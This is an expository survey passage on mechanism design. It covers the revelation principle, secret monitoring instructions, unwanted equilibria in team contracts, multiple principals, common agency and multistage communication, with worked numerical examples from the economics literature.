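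To keep Robinson honest, the principal gives up Friday's work on the days when Friday shirks. Rahman notes that the principal may be able to avoid this loss by giving Friday a harmless secret instruction instead, such as changing the colour of his socks. Many organisations already use similar tests. The American airport security agency superimposes pictures of bombs on its inspectors' screens, and employers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk mix images of known quality with the ones they want workers to check.

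The method also deals with the worry that every monitor needs another monitor behind him. Suppose Robinson can cheat in a way that no signal would reveal. His reports must then have the same probabilities as if he had monitored properly, whatever Friday does, so the principal can still use them to detect Friday's shirking. She can therefore let Robinson cheat in that way. If he can then deviate again without being detected, she can allow that too. Under reasonable assumptions, such as a finite number of choices, this process ends, so only the worker's shirking has to be detectable.

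Robinson and Friday can defeat the scheme by talking. Friday could tell Robinson what the principal told him to do, and Robinson could then give the right report without monitoring, while Friday stayed idle. Rahman replies, correctly, that keeping quiet is still an equilibrium, since nothing obliges Friday to reveal his instructions or Robinson to believe him. But both men would gain from sharing the information, so the principal would be relying on them not to look for a better arrangement.

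### When the agents play a different equilibrium

The same weakness affects any plan that guarantees only that honesty and obedience form an equilibrium. Demski and Sappington, and separately Mookherjee, pointed out in 1984 that agents may prefer another equilibrium of the principal's best contract. *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* (Glover, 2012) gives a numerical example. Two managers run separate divisions, and effort costs each of them 1. The cheapest contract that makes mutual effort an equilibrium pays a manager 10 if his division succeeds and the other's fails. The probability of that outcome depends on what both managers do.

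| | The other manager works | The other manager shirks |
|---|---|---|
| He works | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| He shirks | 0 | 0.10 |

If both managers work, each expects 10 × 0.10 − 1 = 0, and one who shirks while the other works also gets 0, so both working is an equilibrium. If both shirk, each expects 10 × 0.10 = 1, and one who works while the other shirks expects only 10 × 0.15 − 1 = 0.5. Both shirking is therefore also an equilibrium, and both managers prefer it.

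The owner can eliminate it by doubling the bonus to slightly more than 20. Each manager then prefers to work whatever the other does, but the owner's expected payment to each rises from 1 to 2.

Glover describes a cheaper remedy, based on work with Anil Arya, in which each manager forecasts his own division's result. A tiny reward for accuracy, based on a small amount ε, makes it best for him to forecast success if he worked and failure if he shirked. If one manager forecasts failure, the other's bonus rises from about 10 to about 20. A manager who expects his colleague to shirk therefore expects that colleague to forecast failure, and prefers to work for the higher bonus. Both managers work and forecast success, and the owner pays hardly more than under the original contract.

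This remedy assumes that managers respond to very small gains. If both managers shirk and falsely forecast success, each could gain only 0.1ε by forecasting failure instead. Two managers who trusted each other might well ignore so small a gain. The owner can increase ε, but the remedy then costs more.

An equilibrium the principal does not want may also be worse for the agents. In the model in Winter (2024), *Incentives and Discrimination*, a lecture that presents results Eyal Winter published in 2004, a project succeeds only if every worker completes his task. A worker who makes an effort always completes his task, while one who shirks completes it with a lower probability. Suppose there are two workers, effort costs each of them 1, and a shirker completes his task with probability 1/2. If each receives a bonus of 2 when the project succeeds, mutual effort is an equilibrium in which each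 gains 1. But if each expects the other to shirk, both shirk and gain only 0.5. If they could agree on what to do, they would both work. Winter shows that bonuses of this size are enough when workers can coordinate.

If they can't, the principal has to pay more. A worker who expects the other to shirk needs a bonus of 4, because his effort then raises the chance of success only from 1/4 to 1/2. She can promise one worker 4, so that he works whatever the other does, and the other 2, which is enough because he knows the first will work. (Each bonus has to be slightly higher to break ties.) Her total rises from 4 to 6, and she treats identical workers unequally.

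Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, found that she can lower the total by making the offers privately. For example, she can draw a random number from 1 to 10, give it to a randomly chosen worker, and give the next number up to the other. Each worker sees only his own number. She offers 4 to a worker with number 1, 2 to a worker with number 11, and 2.67 to anyone else.

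A worker with number 1 works whatever he expects the other to do. A worker with number 2 knows that the other has 1 or 3, with equal probability, so he is at least half sure that the other will work, and a bonus of 2.67 is enough for him. A worker with number 3 can infer this, so he too is at least half sure that the other will work, and the same reasoning continues up to number 11. The principal pays 5.40 on average. If she draws from a longer list of numbers, the bonuses of 4 and 2 become rarer, almost every worker receives the same offer, and the total approaches 5.33.

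The following table extends the calculation to larger teams, using the general formulas from both papers.

| Workers | Mutual effort is one equilibrium | Only equilibrium, public offers | Only equilibrium, private offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5.33 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 | 10.29 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,046 | 100.1 |

With public offers, each extra worker doubles the highest bonus, because someone has to be willing to work even if all the others shirk. The payments to three workers are 8, 4 and 2. Private offers avoid most of this cost, but with a team of ten the principal still pays five times the minimum.

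If workers can prove to each other what they have been offered, the saving disappears and the public column applies again. Halac and colleagues suggest this may help explain why many firms forbid employees to discuss their pay. In their model, secrecy also removes the reason for paying identical workers differently. Firms may have other reasons for secrecy or unequal pay that the model leaves out.

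These costs arise because the workers' efforts are complements. If several workers instead look for the same fault, each one's effort matters more when the others shirk. A bonus large enough to motivate a worker when everyone else works is then more than enough when they don't, so there is no unwanted equilibrium to remove. Dütting and colleagues (2025) prove a weaker version of this result for agents who can each take many actions. If returns diminish, the principal can adjust any contract so that every equilibrium, including those with correlated play, earns her at least a fixed fraction of what she originally hoped for.

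### When the principal misreports one agent to another

Agents may also have reason to distrust the principal. If she hears each agent's report in private, she can lie to one agent about what another said. This matters most when she uses one agent's report to check another's.

Suppose a buyer wants one delivery from each of two suppliers. Each supplier's cost is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and their costs are the same with probability 3/4. If she dealt with them separately, she would have to pay each of them 2, and a supplier with a cost of 1 would keep a rent of 1. She can eliminate these rents by comparing the suppliers' reports. A supplier who reports a low cost gets 1. A supplier who reports a high cost gets 2.5 if the other does too, and 0.5 if the other reports a low cost. A high-cost supplier who reports honestly expects (3/4) × 2.5 + (1/4) × 0.5 = 2, which just covers his cost.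 A low-cost supplier who claims a high cost expects (1/4) × 2.5 + (3/4) × 0.5 = 1, no more than he gets by being honest.

This works for any correlation between the costs, however slight, provided she can impose large enough rewards and penalties.

| Probability that both costs are the same | Pay for a high report if the other is high | Pay for a high report if the other is low | Average payment to each supplier |
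|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 0.51 | 26.5 | −23.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Few real contracts look like the third row, and economists have long been uneasy about the sudden jump between it and the fourth. Dequiedt and Martimort (2006), in *Mechanism Design with Private Communication*, trace both problems to the assumption that the buyer passes on reports truthfully. If the suppliers cannot see each other's reports, the buyer can tell any supplier who reports a high cost that the other reported a low one. In the first row she would then pay 0.5 instead of 2.5. A high-cost supplier who foresaw this would refuse to take part.

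They therefore require that the principal never gain by misreporting one agent to another, and they prove a version of the revelation principle for mechanisms that meet this condition. When the agents run separate projects, the solution is a *sell-out contract*, in which each agent keeps the whole return from his project and pays the principal a fee that depends only on his own report. What she tells him about the other agent doesn't change her fee, so she has no reason to lie. The other agent's report can still affect how much he produces, because she is indifferent to his output.

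In a team whose members' efforts are perfect complements, each agent gets only part of the return but still pays a fee based on his own report. More generally, the principal can offer each agent a menu of price schedules and then choose the quantities she likes best. These contracts resemble ordinary bilateral deals much more than the payments in the table do.

Comparing reports still helps the principal under this condition, but it no longer removes all the agents' rents. As the correlation weakens, her best mechanism gradually approaches the one for unrelated costs, so the jump disappears. If the costs are unrelated, the condition does not make her worse off, because she can always do as well as she could without it by using a mechanism she has no reason to manipulate.

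The problem also affects secret recommendations. After Robinson reports that Friday worked, the principal could avoid paying either of them by claiming that she had told Friday to shirk. Rahman prevents this by assuming that she can later prove what she recommended, for example using a copy kept in a sealed envelope by someone both men trust. He shows that without such proof, she can still get almost the same result by asking Friday whether he worked.

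## Several principals, each with agents of their own

In the last third of his 1982 article, Myerson considered several principals. Each principal and her agents form a *corporation*. Agents cannot change employers and take instructions only from their own principal. But anyone's payoff may depend on the types and decisions in every corporation. Forges and colleagues give the example of manufacturers who each sell through one retailer. A retailer knows his own costs or the demand for the product, and his sales also depend on the terms the rival manufacturer gives her retailer.

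### How one principal's choice limits another's

With two corporations, an agent's expected payoff depends on both mechanisms. Suppose agent i in corporation 1 has type tᵢ, reports rᵢ and reacts to recommendations with the rule δᵢ, while everyone else is honest and obedient. He expects

Σ p(t₋ᵢ, t₂ | tᵢ) Σ π₁(d₁ | t₋ᵢ, rᵢ) π₂(d₂ | t₂) uᵢ(d₁′, d₂, t).

Here t₋ᵢ lists his colleagues' types and t₂ lists the types in corporation 2. The direct mechanisms π₁ and π₂ select the decisions d₁ and d₂, and d₁′ is d₁ with δᵢ(dᵢ) in place of dᵢ. The first sum runs over t₋ᵢ and t₂, and the second runs over d₁ and d₂.

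Whether π₁ is incentive compatible therefore depends on π₂. Let F₁(π₂) be the set of mechanisms that are incentive compatible for corporation 1 when corporation 2 uses π₂. If principal 1 takes π₂ as given, the revelation principle still applies, and she can find her best mechanism in F₁(π₂) by linear programming.

A *principals' equilibrium* is a pair of mechanisms, each of which is the best incentive-compatible choice for its principal given the other. One principal's choice changes which mechanisms are available to the other, so this is not quite a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game, where each player's list of strategies is fixed. Economists call a game where one player's choice changes another's options a *generalised game*, and Gérard Debreu studied such games in 1952.

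There is always a pair of mechanisms that is incentive compatible on both sides. But Myerson found an example in which no such pair is also the best choice for both principals.

### An example with no equilibrium

Two firms each have an owner and a manager. Each owner chooses among plans A, B and C. Only her manager knows whether plan A or plan B suits the firm. Both are equally likely, and what suits one firm is unrelated to what suits the other. The managers have no private decisions to make. The plans are invented, but the payoffs are Myerson's. The owner's payoff is listed first.

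| | Plan A suits the firm | Plan B suits the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Owner chooses plan A | 6, 1 | 0, z |
| Owner chooses plan B | 0, z | 6, 1 |
| Owner chooses plan C | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |

The firms are connected because each manager's payoff from an unsuitable plan, denoted z, depends on the other firm's owner. For manager 1, z is 1 if owner 2 chooses plan C and 2 otherwise. For manager 2, z is 2 if owner 1 chooses plan C and 1 otherwise.

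Each owner would like to follow her manager's report and earn 6. If z is certain to be 1, the manager gets 1 from either plan and is willing to be honest. If z might be 2, he prefers the unsuitable plan, so he lies.

A lottery over plans does not help her. Let X be the probability that she chooses plan A after the report "A", plus the probability that she chooses plan B after the report "B". Let Y be the same sum for choosing the opposite plan after each report. Adding the honesty constraints for the manager's two types gives X + zY ≥ zX + Y, where z is now its expected value. This simplifies to (z − 1)(X − Y) ≤ 0. The owner's expected payoff is 5 + (X − 5Y)/2. If z is above 1, X cannot exceed Y, so her expected payoff is at most 5 − 2Y. She therefore does best by always choosing plan C, which makes both X and Y zero.

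Owner 1 follows her manager's reports if owner 2 always chooses plan C, and otherwise always chooses plan C herself. Owner 2 follows her manager's reports if owner 1 never chooses plan C, and otherwise always chooses plan C. These best replies form a cycle:

1. If owner 2 always chooses plan C, owner 1 follows her manager's reports.
2. Owner 1 then never chooses plan C, so owner 2 follows her manager's reports too.
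3. Owner 2 is then choosing plan A or B, so owner 1 switches to plan C.
4. Owner 2 then switches to plan C as well, and the cycle starts again.

Ordinary games often have cycles like this, and players can escape them by randomising, because a small change in one player's probabilities makes only a small change in what the other can earn. Here, a small change can have a large effect. If owner 2 chooses plan A or B just one time in 1,000, z averages 1.001 for manager 1, and the most owner 1 can earn falls from 6 to 5, just as it would if owner 2 never chose plan C.

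### The cause

Forges and colleagues give a smaller example without private information. Two firms each have an owner and a worker, who either works or rests. Each owner gets a payoff of 1 if her worker works and 0 if he rests, and she can only make recommendations. A worker who rests gets 0. If worker 1 works, he gets −1 if worker 2 also works and 0 if worker 2 rests. If worker 2 works, he gets 0 if worker 1 also works and −1 if worker 1 rests.

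Suppose worker 2 never works. Owner 1 can then get worker 1 to work, and does. But this makes worker 2 willing to work, so owner 2 would recommend working. Now suppose worker 2 works with some positive probability. Worker 1 then insists on resting, which makes worker 2 unwilling to work, so neither case can be an equilibrium.

In both examples, an arbitrarily small change in one mechanism removes options from the other principal. Owner 1 can recommend anything if worker 2 never works, but can recommend only rest if worker 2 works with a probability of one in a million. This is a failure of *lower hemicontinuity*. The standard existence theorems for generalised games assume that each player's options change continuously with the others' choices. That condition holds, for example, if agents don't care what happens in the other corporation, because the incentive constraints then never change.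 In that case, a principals' equilibrium always exists.

### Quasi-equilibrium

Myerson's response was a weaker concept. Two mechanisms form a *quasi-equilibrium* if each is incentive compatible given the other, and there are mechanisms arbitrarily close to them against which neither principal has a better incentive-compatible alternative. A principal may therefore pass up a profitable change if a tiny change in the other mechanism would make it unworkable. The agents' constraints still hold exactly. (The formal definition in Forges and colleagues also requires the nearby mechanisms to be incentive compatible given each other, but their own example needs this looser version.)

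Myerson proved that a quasi-equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many types and decisions. According to *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (Roberson, 2026), the proof first permits mechanisms that let agents gain up to ε by cheating. Each principal's set of permitted mechanisms then changes continuously with the other principals' mechanisms, because a principal can mix any permitted mechanism with a little of an exactly incentive-compatible one. This brings the gain from cheating below ε, so the mixture remains permitted when the other mechanisms change slightly. An equilibrium therefore exists for every positive ε, and some sequence of these equilibria approaches a quasi-equilibrium as ε shrinks to zero.

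Roberson works this out for Myerson's example. Suppose owner 1 follows her manager's report with probability x₁ and otherwise chooses plan C, and owner 2 does the same with probability x₂. Manager 1 gains x₁x₂ by lying, and manager 2 gains x₂(1 − x₁). Each owner wants to follow reports as often as she can, so she raises her probability until her manager's gain reaches ε, which gives x₁ = 1/2 and x₂ = 2ε. If ε is 0.05, owner 2 follows her manager's report one time in ten, and the owners earn 5.5 and 5.1. As ε approaches zero, owner 1 still follows half the reports, while owner 2 almost always chooses plan C.

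The limit is a quasi-equilibrium, but so is the pair of mechanisms Myerson discussed, in which both owners always choose plan C. If owner 2 always chooses plan C, owner 1 can follow her manager's reports with any frequency and earn anything from 5 to 6. In the smaller example, worker 2 must rest, but worker 1 can work always, sometimes or never. In each example, quasi-equilibrium therefore determines what one firm does but puts little restriction on the other.

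Owner 1 could earn 6 by following every report, but it is reasonable for her to settle for 5 if she cannot be sure what her manager believes about the other firm. He is only just willing to be honest. If he suspects that owner 2 might choose plan A or B, he prefers to lie, and owner 1 gets nothing.

Roberson proposes relaxing the agents' constraints instead. The principals choose the best mechanism available, and the agents do not cheat if they expect to gain at most ε by it. Roberson proves that such an equilibrium exists for every positive ε, even in many settings with infinitely many types and decisions. However, the prediction depends on agents ignoring small gains, and the limit as ε approaches zero need not be an exact equilibrium. In Myerson's example, owner 1 would deviate from the limit by following every report.

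An exact equilibrium does exist in a class of contests that Roberson studies. Each firm is a principal with one agent, who has private information and may refuse to take part. The firm's share of a prize rises with its output, with diminishing returns. Some level of output must also be profitable for every type, whatever the rivals do. These conditions prevent the sudden loss of options that rules out equilibrium in Myerson's example.

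### Principals who propose mechanisms in secret

Myerson's concept compares mechanisms without describing how the principals introduce them. Forges and her co-authors set out an explicit *corporations' game*:

1. The principals simultaneously propose mechanisms, which need not be direct. Each agent sees only his own principal's.
2. The agents learn their types and report to their own principals.
3. Each mechanism selects its principal's decision and sends private messages to her agents.
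4. The agents take their private decisions.

They look for perfect Bayesian equilibria, in which people also behave sensibly after unexpected events. If a principal proposes something unexpected, her agents still assume that the other corporation is carrying on as planned, because she knows no more about that corporation than they do.

In such an equilibrium, a principal does not change her mechanism if her agents have at least one sensible response that would leave her no better off. A principals' equilibrium requires more, namely that she would not gain from the change under any equilibrium among her agents. Forges and colleagues prove that every principals' equilibrium is an outcome of the corporations' game if, in each corporation, either every combination of the agents' types is possible or the agents have no private decisions (the two conditions from section 3).

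The converse is false even with one principal. Suppose an agent is indifferent between actions a and b, and his principal prefers a. Under Myerson's concept, he takes a, but he could also take b in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, whatever mechanism she proposes. Whitmeyer (2026) proves in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* that the revelation principle can hold in all environments only if the principal assumes that her agents play her favourite equilibrium.

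Without that assumption, both examples above have equilibria. In Myerson's, both owners can always choose plan C. If owner 1 follows her manager's reports instead, the manager gets 1 whatever he says, so he has no reason not to always say "A". She would then earn 3 on average, less than the 5 she gets from plan C. She can't make him prefer honesty, since she has no money to offer him. In the smaller example, both workers can always rest. Andrea Attar, Eloisa Campioni and Gwenaël Piaser had already found an equilibrium of this kind for Myerson's example in 2023, in a version where agents see both mechanisms.

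Forges and colleagues prove that the corporations' game always has an equilibrium if the principals have no enforceable decisions, because the agents can ignore their principals' messages and play an equilibrium of the game among themselves. Their 2024 article leaves open whether an equilibrium always exists when principals do have enforceable decisions, and whether every quasi-equilibrium is an outcome of the corporations' game. If the second is true, the first follows from Myerson's existence theorem.

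Under the same conditions on types and private decisions, restricting the principals to direct mechanisms in this game loses none of the equilibrium outcomes, but it may add new ones. A complicated mechanism might have only one equilibrium, which the principal likes, while its direct version also has one that she dislikes. The agents could then deter her from using the direct version by playing the equilibrium she dislikes, but they could not deter her from using the complicated one. Forges and colleagues show that no outcomes are added if each corporation has only one agent, or if the principals have no enforceable decisions and every combination of types is possible. They suspect that outcomes can be added in other cases but have no example.

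### When agents can see the other principal's mechanism

These results depend on secrecy. Suppose instead that every agent sees both mechanisms. Forges and colleagues consider two principals in a prisoner's dilemma, described here as two owners who each decide whether to compete or hold back.

| | Owner 2 holds back | Owner 2 competes |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Owner 1 competes | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

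Each owner has one agent, who doesn't care what happens and has no private information when he is hired, so he has nothing to report in a direct mechanism. If the owners can use only direct mechanisms, both compete and each gets 1.

The owners can do better if each asks her agent whether the other owner has adopted the same rule, and holds back only if he says yes. Both then hold back and get 2. If one owner adopts a different rule, the other will compete, and the owner who deviated will get at most 1. The agents have no reason to lie, although a small bribe from the other owner could give an agent one.

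The usual revelation principle fails here because an agent in a direct mechanism reports only the type he started with. An agent who has seen the other principal's mechanism has information beyond his type, and a mechanism that lets him report this information can achieve outcomes that no direct mechanism can.

Making mechanisms public can also break an equilibrium among the principals. In another example, principal 2 matches her decision to the type her agent reports. The agent wants that decision to match his true type if principal 1 chooses a, and to differ from it if principal 1 chooses b. Principal 1 always wants a mismatch. If the mechanisms are secret, she gains nothing by switching from a to b, because the agent doesn't notice and still reports honestly. If they are public, he sees the switch and lies, which produces the mismatch she wants.

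### Principals who share an agent

Economists use the term *common agency* when several principals deal with the same agent. In *Common Agency* (1986), Bernheim and Whinston mention a model of sharecroppers who answer to both a landlord and a creditor. The shared agent knows what every principal is offering, and what he accepts from one depends on what he can get from the others.

Suppose a café would pay up to 10 for one crate of bread and 16 for two, but has no use for a third. Two bakeries, A and B, can each bake one crate at no cost and a second at a cost of 7. The café has no private information, so a direct mechanism is a single offer. The most A can charge for a crate depends on what B offers.

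| B's offer | Café's gain without A | Café's gain with a crate from A, before paying A | Most A can charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crate for 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| One crate for 4 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| One crate for 4 or two for 8 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

If each bakery makes a single offer, both charge 6. A price of 4 can't last, since either bakery could raise its price to 6 without losing the sale. But if both bakeries also offer two crates for 8, a price of 4 is an equilibrium. Neither can charge more, because the café would buy both crates from the other. And neither wants to take over the other's sale, since selling two crates would earn it only 8 − 7 = 1. The two-crate offers keep the price down even though the café never accepts them and buys one crate from each bakery.

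The *menu theorem*, which Michael Peters proved in 2001 and David Martimort and Lars Stole proved in 2002, is that any equilibrium outcome of any mechanisms for a common agent can also arise if each principal just offers a menu and lets the agent choose. This avoids the infinite regress that arises if one tries to restore the revelation principle by having each principal ask the agent about the others' offers. Those offers may themselves depend on what the agent says about the first principal's offer, and so on.

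The theorem doesn't show which menus to expect. Feng (2026), in *Decomposing Common Agency*, reduces each principal's problem to an ordinary one with a single principal. For each option a principal might offer, the analyst calculates the most the agent could gain by combining it with the rivals' menus. The two middle columns of the table show these gains for the café. The principal then designs her mechanism as though these gains were the agent's preferences.

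Feng shows that the separate solutions form an equilibrium if the agent can break ties in every principal's favour at once. The café has to break such a tie when it buys from both bakeries at a price of 4, because it would gain just as much by buying two crates from one of them. If the agent is never indifferent, the method finds exactly the equilibria in which every item on every menu is chosen by some type. It therefore misses equilibria that depend on unused offers, like the bakeries' two-crate deal. These results assume that each principal cares only about her own part of the outcome and the agent's type.

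Principals who share several agents can also control how much each agent knows. Feng cites a 2025 result by Attar, Campioni, Thomas Mariotti and Alessandro Pavan that competing principals can do better by privately telling different agents different things about their decision rules. An agent can tell one principal what he knows about another's rule, so a principal who tells him less limits what her rivals can learn and react to. Principals can't do this with public menus or any other rules that all the agents can see.

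### Several principals without full commitment

The menu theorem assumes that principals keep their promises. Han and Xiong (2026), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment*, drop this assumption for one agent and any number of principals. Each principal's decision has a part x, which a contract can fix, and a part y, which she chooses later. She offers a menu of values of x, and the agent picks one and recommends a y, whereas usually the principal makes recommendations to the agent.

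With one principal, an arrangement works if it meets three conditions. The agent must be willing to take part, and he must not prefer any other available pair of x and y. The principal must also want to follow his recommendation, given what she learns about his type from his choice.

Bester and Strausz's example from section 3, where the principal could commit to a wage but not to the speed of work, shows how this works. In Han and Xiong's form, she offers wages of 5 and 20. An able agent takes 20 and recommends a speed of 10. A weak agent does the same half the time, and otherwise takes 5 and recommends a speed of 5. When an agent takes 20, the principal believes he is able with probability 2/3, and with that belief she would choose a speed of 10 anyway. Her expected payoff is 27.5, the same as when a weak agent lied half the time.

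Bester and Strausz's method works only for finitely many types. Han and Xiong's method also works for infinitely many, for example when a worker's ability can be any number between 0 and 1, and it doesn't need a device to garble the agent's reports.

With several principals, the contracts an analyst has to consider depend on who can see them. If all contracts and communications are public, a principal can take her rivals' into account when she chooses y, but if they are private, she has to infer what her rivals and the agent have agreed. Han and Xiong identify the smallest set of contracts that covers every equilibrium outcome in the public case. In the private case, that set is still enough for a weak definition of equilibrium, but a more robust definition requires a different set.

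## Problems that unfold over several stages

So far, each agent has reported once and acted once. A manager who runs projects for ten years learns something new each year and can lie about it, disobey, or do both. If he lied last year, he may do best to keep lying this year.

### Reports and actions that alternate

Forges and Myerson each extended the theory to such problems in 1986. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, restate their model, in which every stage has the same four steps:

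1. Each agent privately learns something, which may depend on everything that has happened so far, including hidden actions.
2. Each agent sends a private report to a mediator.
3. The mediator sends each agent a private message.
4. Each agent takes an action.

At each stage of a direct mechanism, an agent tells the mediator what he has just learned and what he did at the previous stage, since she observed neither. She then recommends an action. The mechanism is incentive compatible if an agent cannot raise his expected payoff by using any strategy, across all the stages, other than reporting honestly and following the recommendations, given that the other agents do the same.

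An agent has far more ways to cheat over several stages than in one. In the one-year budget example, a manager with a given project had eight possible plans. Over two years he has 524,288, even if he learns nothing between the years except the quality of his second project. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) organises the constraints against cheating as two nested problems at each stage. The inner problem is to find the agent's best action after each possible report, and the outer problem is to find his best report. If the mechanism chooses the action, only the outer problem remains.

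Forges proved that the revelation principle still holds for Nash equilibrium. As in section 3, the mediator carries out each agent's original strategy for him, but now does so stage by stage, so the agent gains no new way to cheat.

The principle doesn't require an agent who has already lied to be honest afterwards. In 1988 Robert Townsend proposed letting agents report their whole history at every stage, so that an agent who had lied could confess. The designer can then check one deviation at a time. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that reporting this way does not make any new outcomes possible.

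### Telling the agent only what he needs

A mediator often does better by waiting than by working out all her recommendations early and announcing them together. Suppose an owner wants her manager to train a sales team in January and launch a product in March. Only one market will be open, at home or abroad with equal probability, and a disinterested analyst has told the owner which. A launch is worth 2 to the manager in the open market and nothing in the other. Training lowers his payoff by 1. It adds 3 to his payoff from a launch at home but nothing from a launch abroad. The owner gains 4 from the training in either market.

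If the owner tells him in January to train but waits until March to name the market, he expects training to bring him (1/2) × 3 = 1.5, which is more than it costs, so he always trains and she gains 4. If she names the market in January, he trains only when it is the home market, and she gains 2 on average. She still has to name it in March, because otherwise he would choose the wrong market half the time.

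Waiting to tell the manager about the market helps because it replaces two constraints with their average. A manager who knows the market must be willing to train in each case, which requires both 3 ≥ 1 and 0 ≥ 1. If the manager doesn't know the market, the constraint is only 1.5 ≥ 1. Whenever both separate constraints hold, their average holds too, so the owner never loses by withholding information that the manager doesn't yet need.

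### Threats that nobody would carry out

Nash equilibrium places no restriction on what people do in situations that the equilibrium never reaches. *Sequential rationality* adds one by requiring each person's plan to be best for him from every point onwards, given what he believes at that point. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium combines sequentially rational plans with beliefs that follow from Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The rule gives no answer after an event with probability zero, and versions of the concept differ in what people may then believe. *Sequential equilibrium*, a strict version, allows only beliefs that people could reach by supposing that everyone sometimes makes mistakes and then letting the probability of mistakes shrink to zero.

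*Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication* (Gerardi and Myerson, 2005; final version 2007) gives an example of a plan that fails this test. The following story fits the example's payoffs. A factory manager knows whether his machine works, and a salesman knows whether demand is high or low. The machine is never broken when demand is high, and the other three combinations are equally likely. The manager then chooses what to do. His payoff is listed first and the salesman's second.

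| | Machine works, low demand | Machine works, high demand | Machine broken, low demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short run | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Long run | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Repair | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The manager's favourite plan is a short run when demand is low, a long run when it is high and a repair when the machine is broken. The salesman wants a long run whenever the machine works, so he is tempted to report high demand. To deter him, the mediator recommends a short run if she hears that demand is high and the machine is broken, a combination that arises only if someone is lying. When demand is low, an honest salesman expects (1/2) × 0 + (1/2) × 1 = 0.5. If he lies, he also expects (1/2) × 2 + (1/2) × (−1) = 0.5, so he has no reason to lie, and the plan is incentive compatible.

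The manager would never carry out this threat. If his machine is broken, he knows that demand is low, and a short run would give him −1 while a repair would give him 1. But a salesman who expects a repair gets 1.5 on average from lying. The incentive constraints do not rule out the threat because they require the manager to be willing to obey only when the salesman is honest, and an honest salesman never triggers it. Gerardi and Myerson show that if the manager is sequentially rational, no form of communication lets him benefit from what the salesman knows, so his average payoff falls from 1 to 2/3.

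In 1986 Myerson proposed deleting such actions before looking for the best plan. An action is *codominated* if an agent would not take it under any belief, given what he knows and assuming that nobody will take a codominated action later. The definition also covers groups of actions that make sense only together, when at least one agent would always refuse his part. The designer finds these actions by working backwards from the last stage. After she removes them, the remaining incentive constraints are still linear, so she can still use a linear program. In the example, she deletes both kinds of run for a manager with a broken machine, which leaves her no way to threaten the salesman.

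### When the revelation principle survives

As in section 3, these difficulties do not arise in problems with one round of reports and actions if every combination of types is possible. Gerardi and Myerson explain that any recommendation an honest agent receives could then have come from honest reports by the others, so the ordinary constraints already ensure that he wants to follow it.

When some combinations are impossible, direct mechanisms may not be enough. In another example, the mediator deters a lie by recommending one of two actions at random. The agent would take the first only if he thought a certain fact had a probability between 2/3 and 8/9, and the second only if he thought the probability was between 1/9 and 1/3. Under a direct mechanism he must hold the same belief after both recommendations, so he cannot be willing to follow both. The mediator can solve this problem by letting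 the other player send two extra messages.

Sugaya and Wolitzky found a similar failure in problems with several stages. In their example, a worker chooses A, B or C, and a mediator then chooses A or B. The worker's payoff rises by 1 if their choices differ and falls by 3 if she chooses C. She then privately sees a signal, which is equally likely to be good or bad. A supervisor learns only whether the two choices differed, and can punish her by lowering her payoff by 1. Punishing her also lowers his own payoff by 1, unless she chose C and saw the bad signal.

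The mediator wants the worker to match her choice, and threatens punishment if she doesn't. The supervisor will punish only if he is certain that the worker chose C and saw the bad signal. A direct mechanism cannot make him certain, because a worker who had chosen C by mistake would report whichever signal made punishment less likely. The supervisor could therefore never believe that the signal was bad with probability greater than one half.

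One extra message solves the problem. The mediator can give the worker a "free pass", a promise to ignore her later reports. A worker with a pass has no reason to lie. The mediator never gives a pass in equilibrium, but a supervisor who is told to punish can now believe that the mediator mistakenly gave one, that the worker mistakenly chose C and honestly reported the bad signal, and that the mediator then mistakenly broke the promise.

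The supervisor must believe that these three mistakes together are more likely than the single mistake of the worker disobeying. Sequential equilibrium permits this belief because it lets the theorist choose how fast each kind of mistake becomes rare, but a real supervisor might not hold it.

Their main theorem shows that an outcome can arise in a sequential equilibrium, under some form of communication, exactly when it is the outcome of an honest and obedient Nash equilibrium of a direct mechanism that avoids codominated actions. The designer can therefore work out what is achievable using only direct mechanisms, even if she needs an extra message to carry out the result. The revelation principle itself also holds for a more permissive version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but whether it holds for sequential equilibrium depends on the problem.

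| Problem with several stages | Does the revelation principle hold for sequential equilibrium? | Is every Nash outcome also a sequential equilibrium outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Yes | Yes |
| Several agents who only report | Yes | Yes |
| Several agents who each act once and care only about their own action and the state of the world | Yes | Yes |
| Pure moral hazard, with payoffs that add up across stages | Yes | No |
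| Several agents with hidden knowledge and hidden actions | Not always | Not always |

In these results, agents can attribute a surprising message to a mistake by the mediator. Gerardi and Myerson also studied a mediator who never makes mistakes. In their problems with one round of play, ruling out mistakes does not change the possible outcomes if there are at least three players, but it can eliminate some if there are only two. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) avoids sequential equilibrium because players who communicate without a mediator cannot attribute a surprise to a mediator's mistake.

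### Promises about next year

With one agent, the principal can use ordinary incentive constraints, but she still has to choose a decision for every possible history. In many problems she can replace the history with a single number, the agent's *promised utility*, which is the utility he can expect from the rest of the relationship.

Suppose the owner in the budget example employs her manager for two years. Each year he gets a new project, which is equally likely to be good or poor. He sees each budget before spending it. She learns nothing about the first project or his spending before the second year begins. If she uses her best one-year plan twice, she expects 3.83 each year, or 7.67 in total. That plan gives the manager 2.33 a year on average.

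W(w) is the most the owner can earn in the second year if she must give the manager an expected utility of w. W rises in a straight line from 0 at w = 0 to 3.83 at w = 2.33, then falls to 0 at w = 3.5, where she gives every project a large budget. To give him less than 2.33, she uses the best one-year plan with some probability and otherwise gives no budget.

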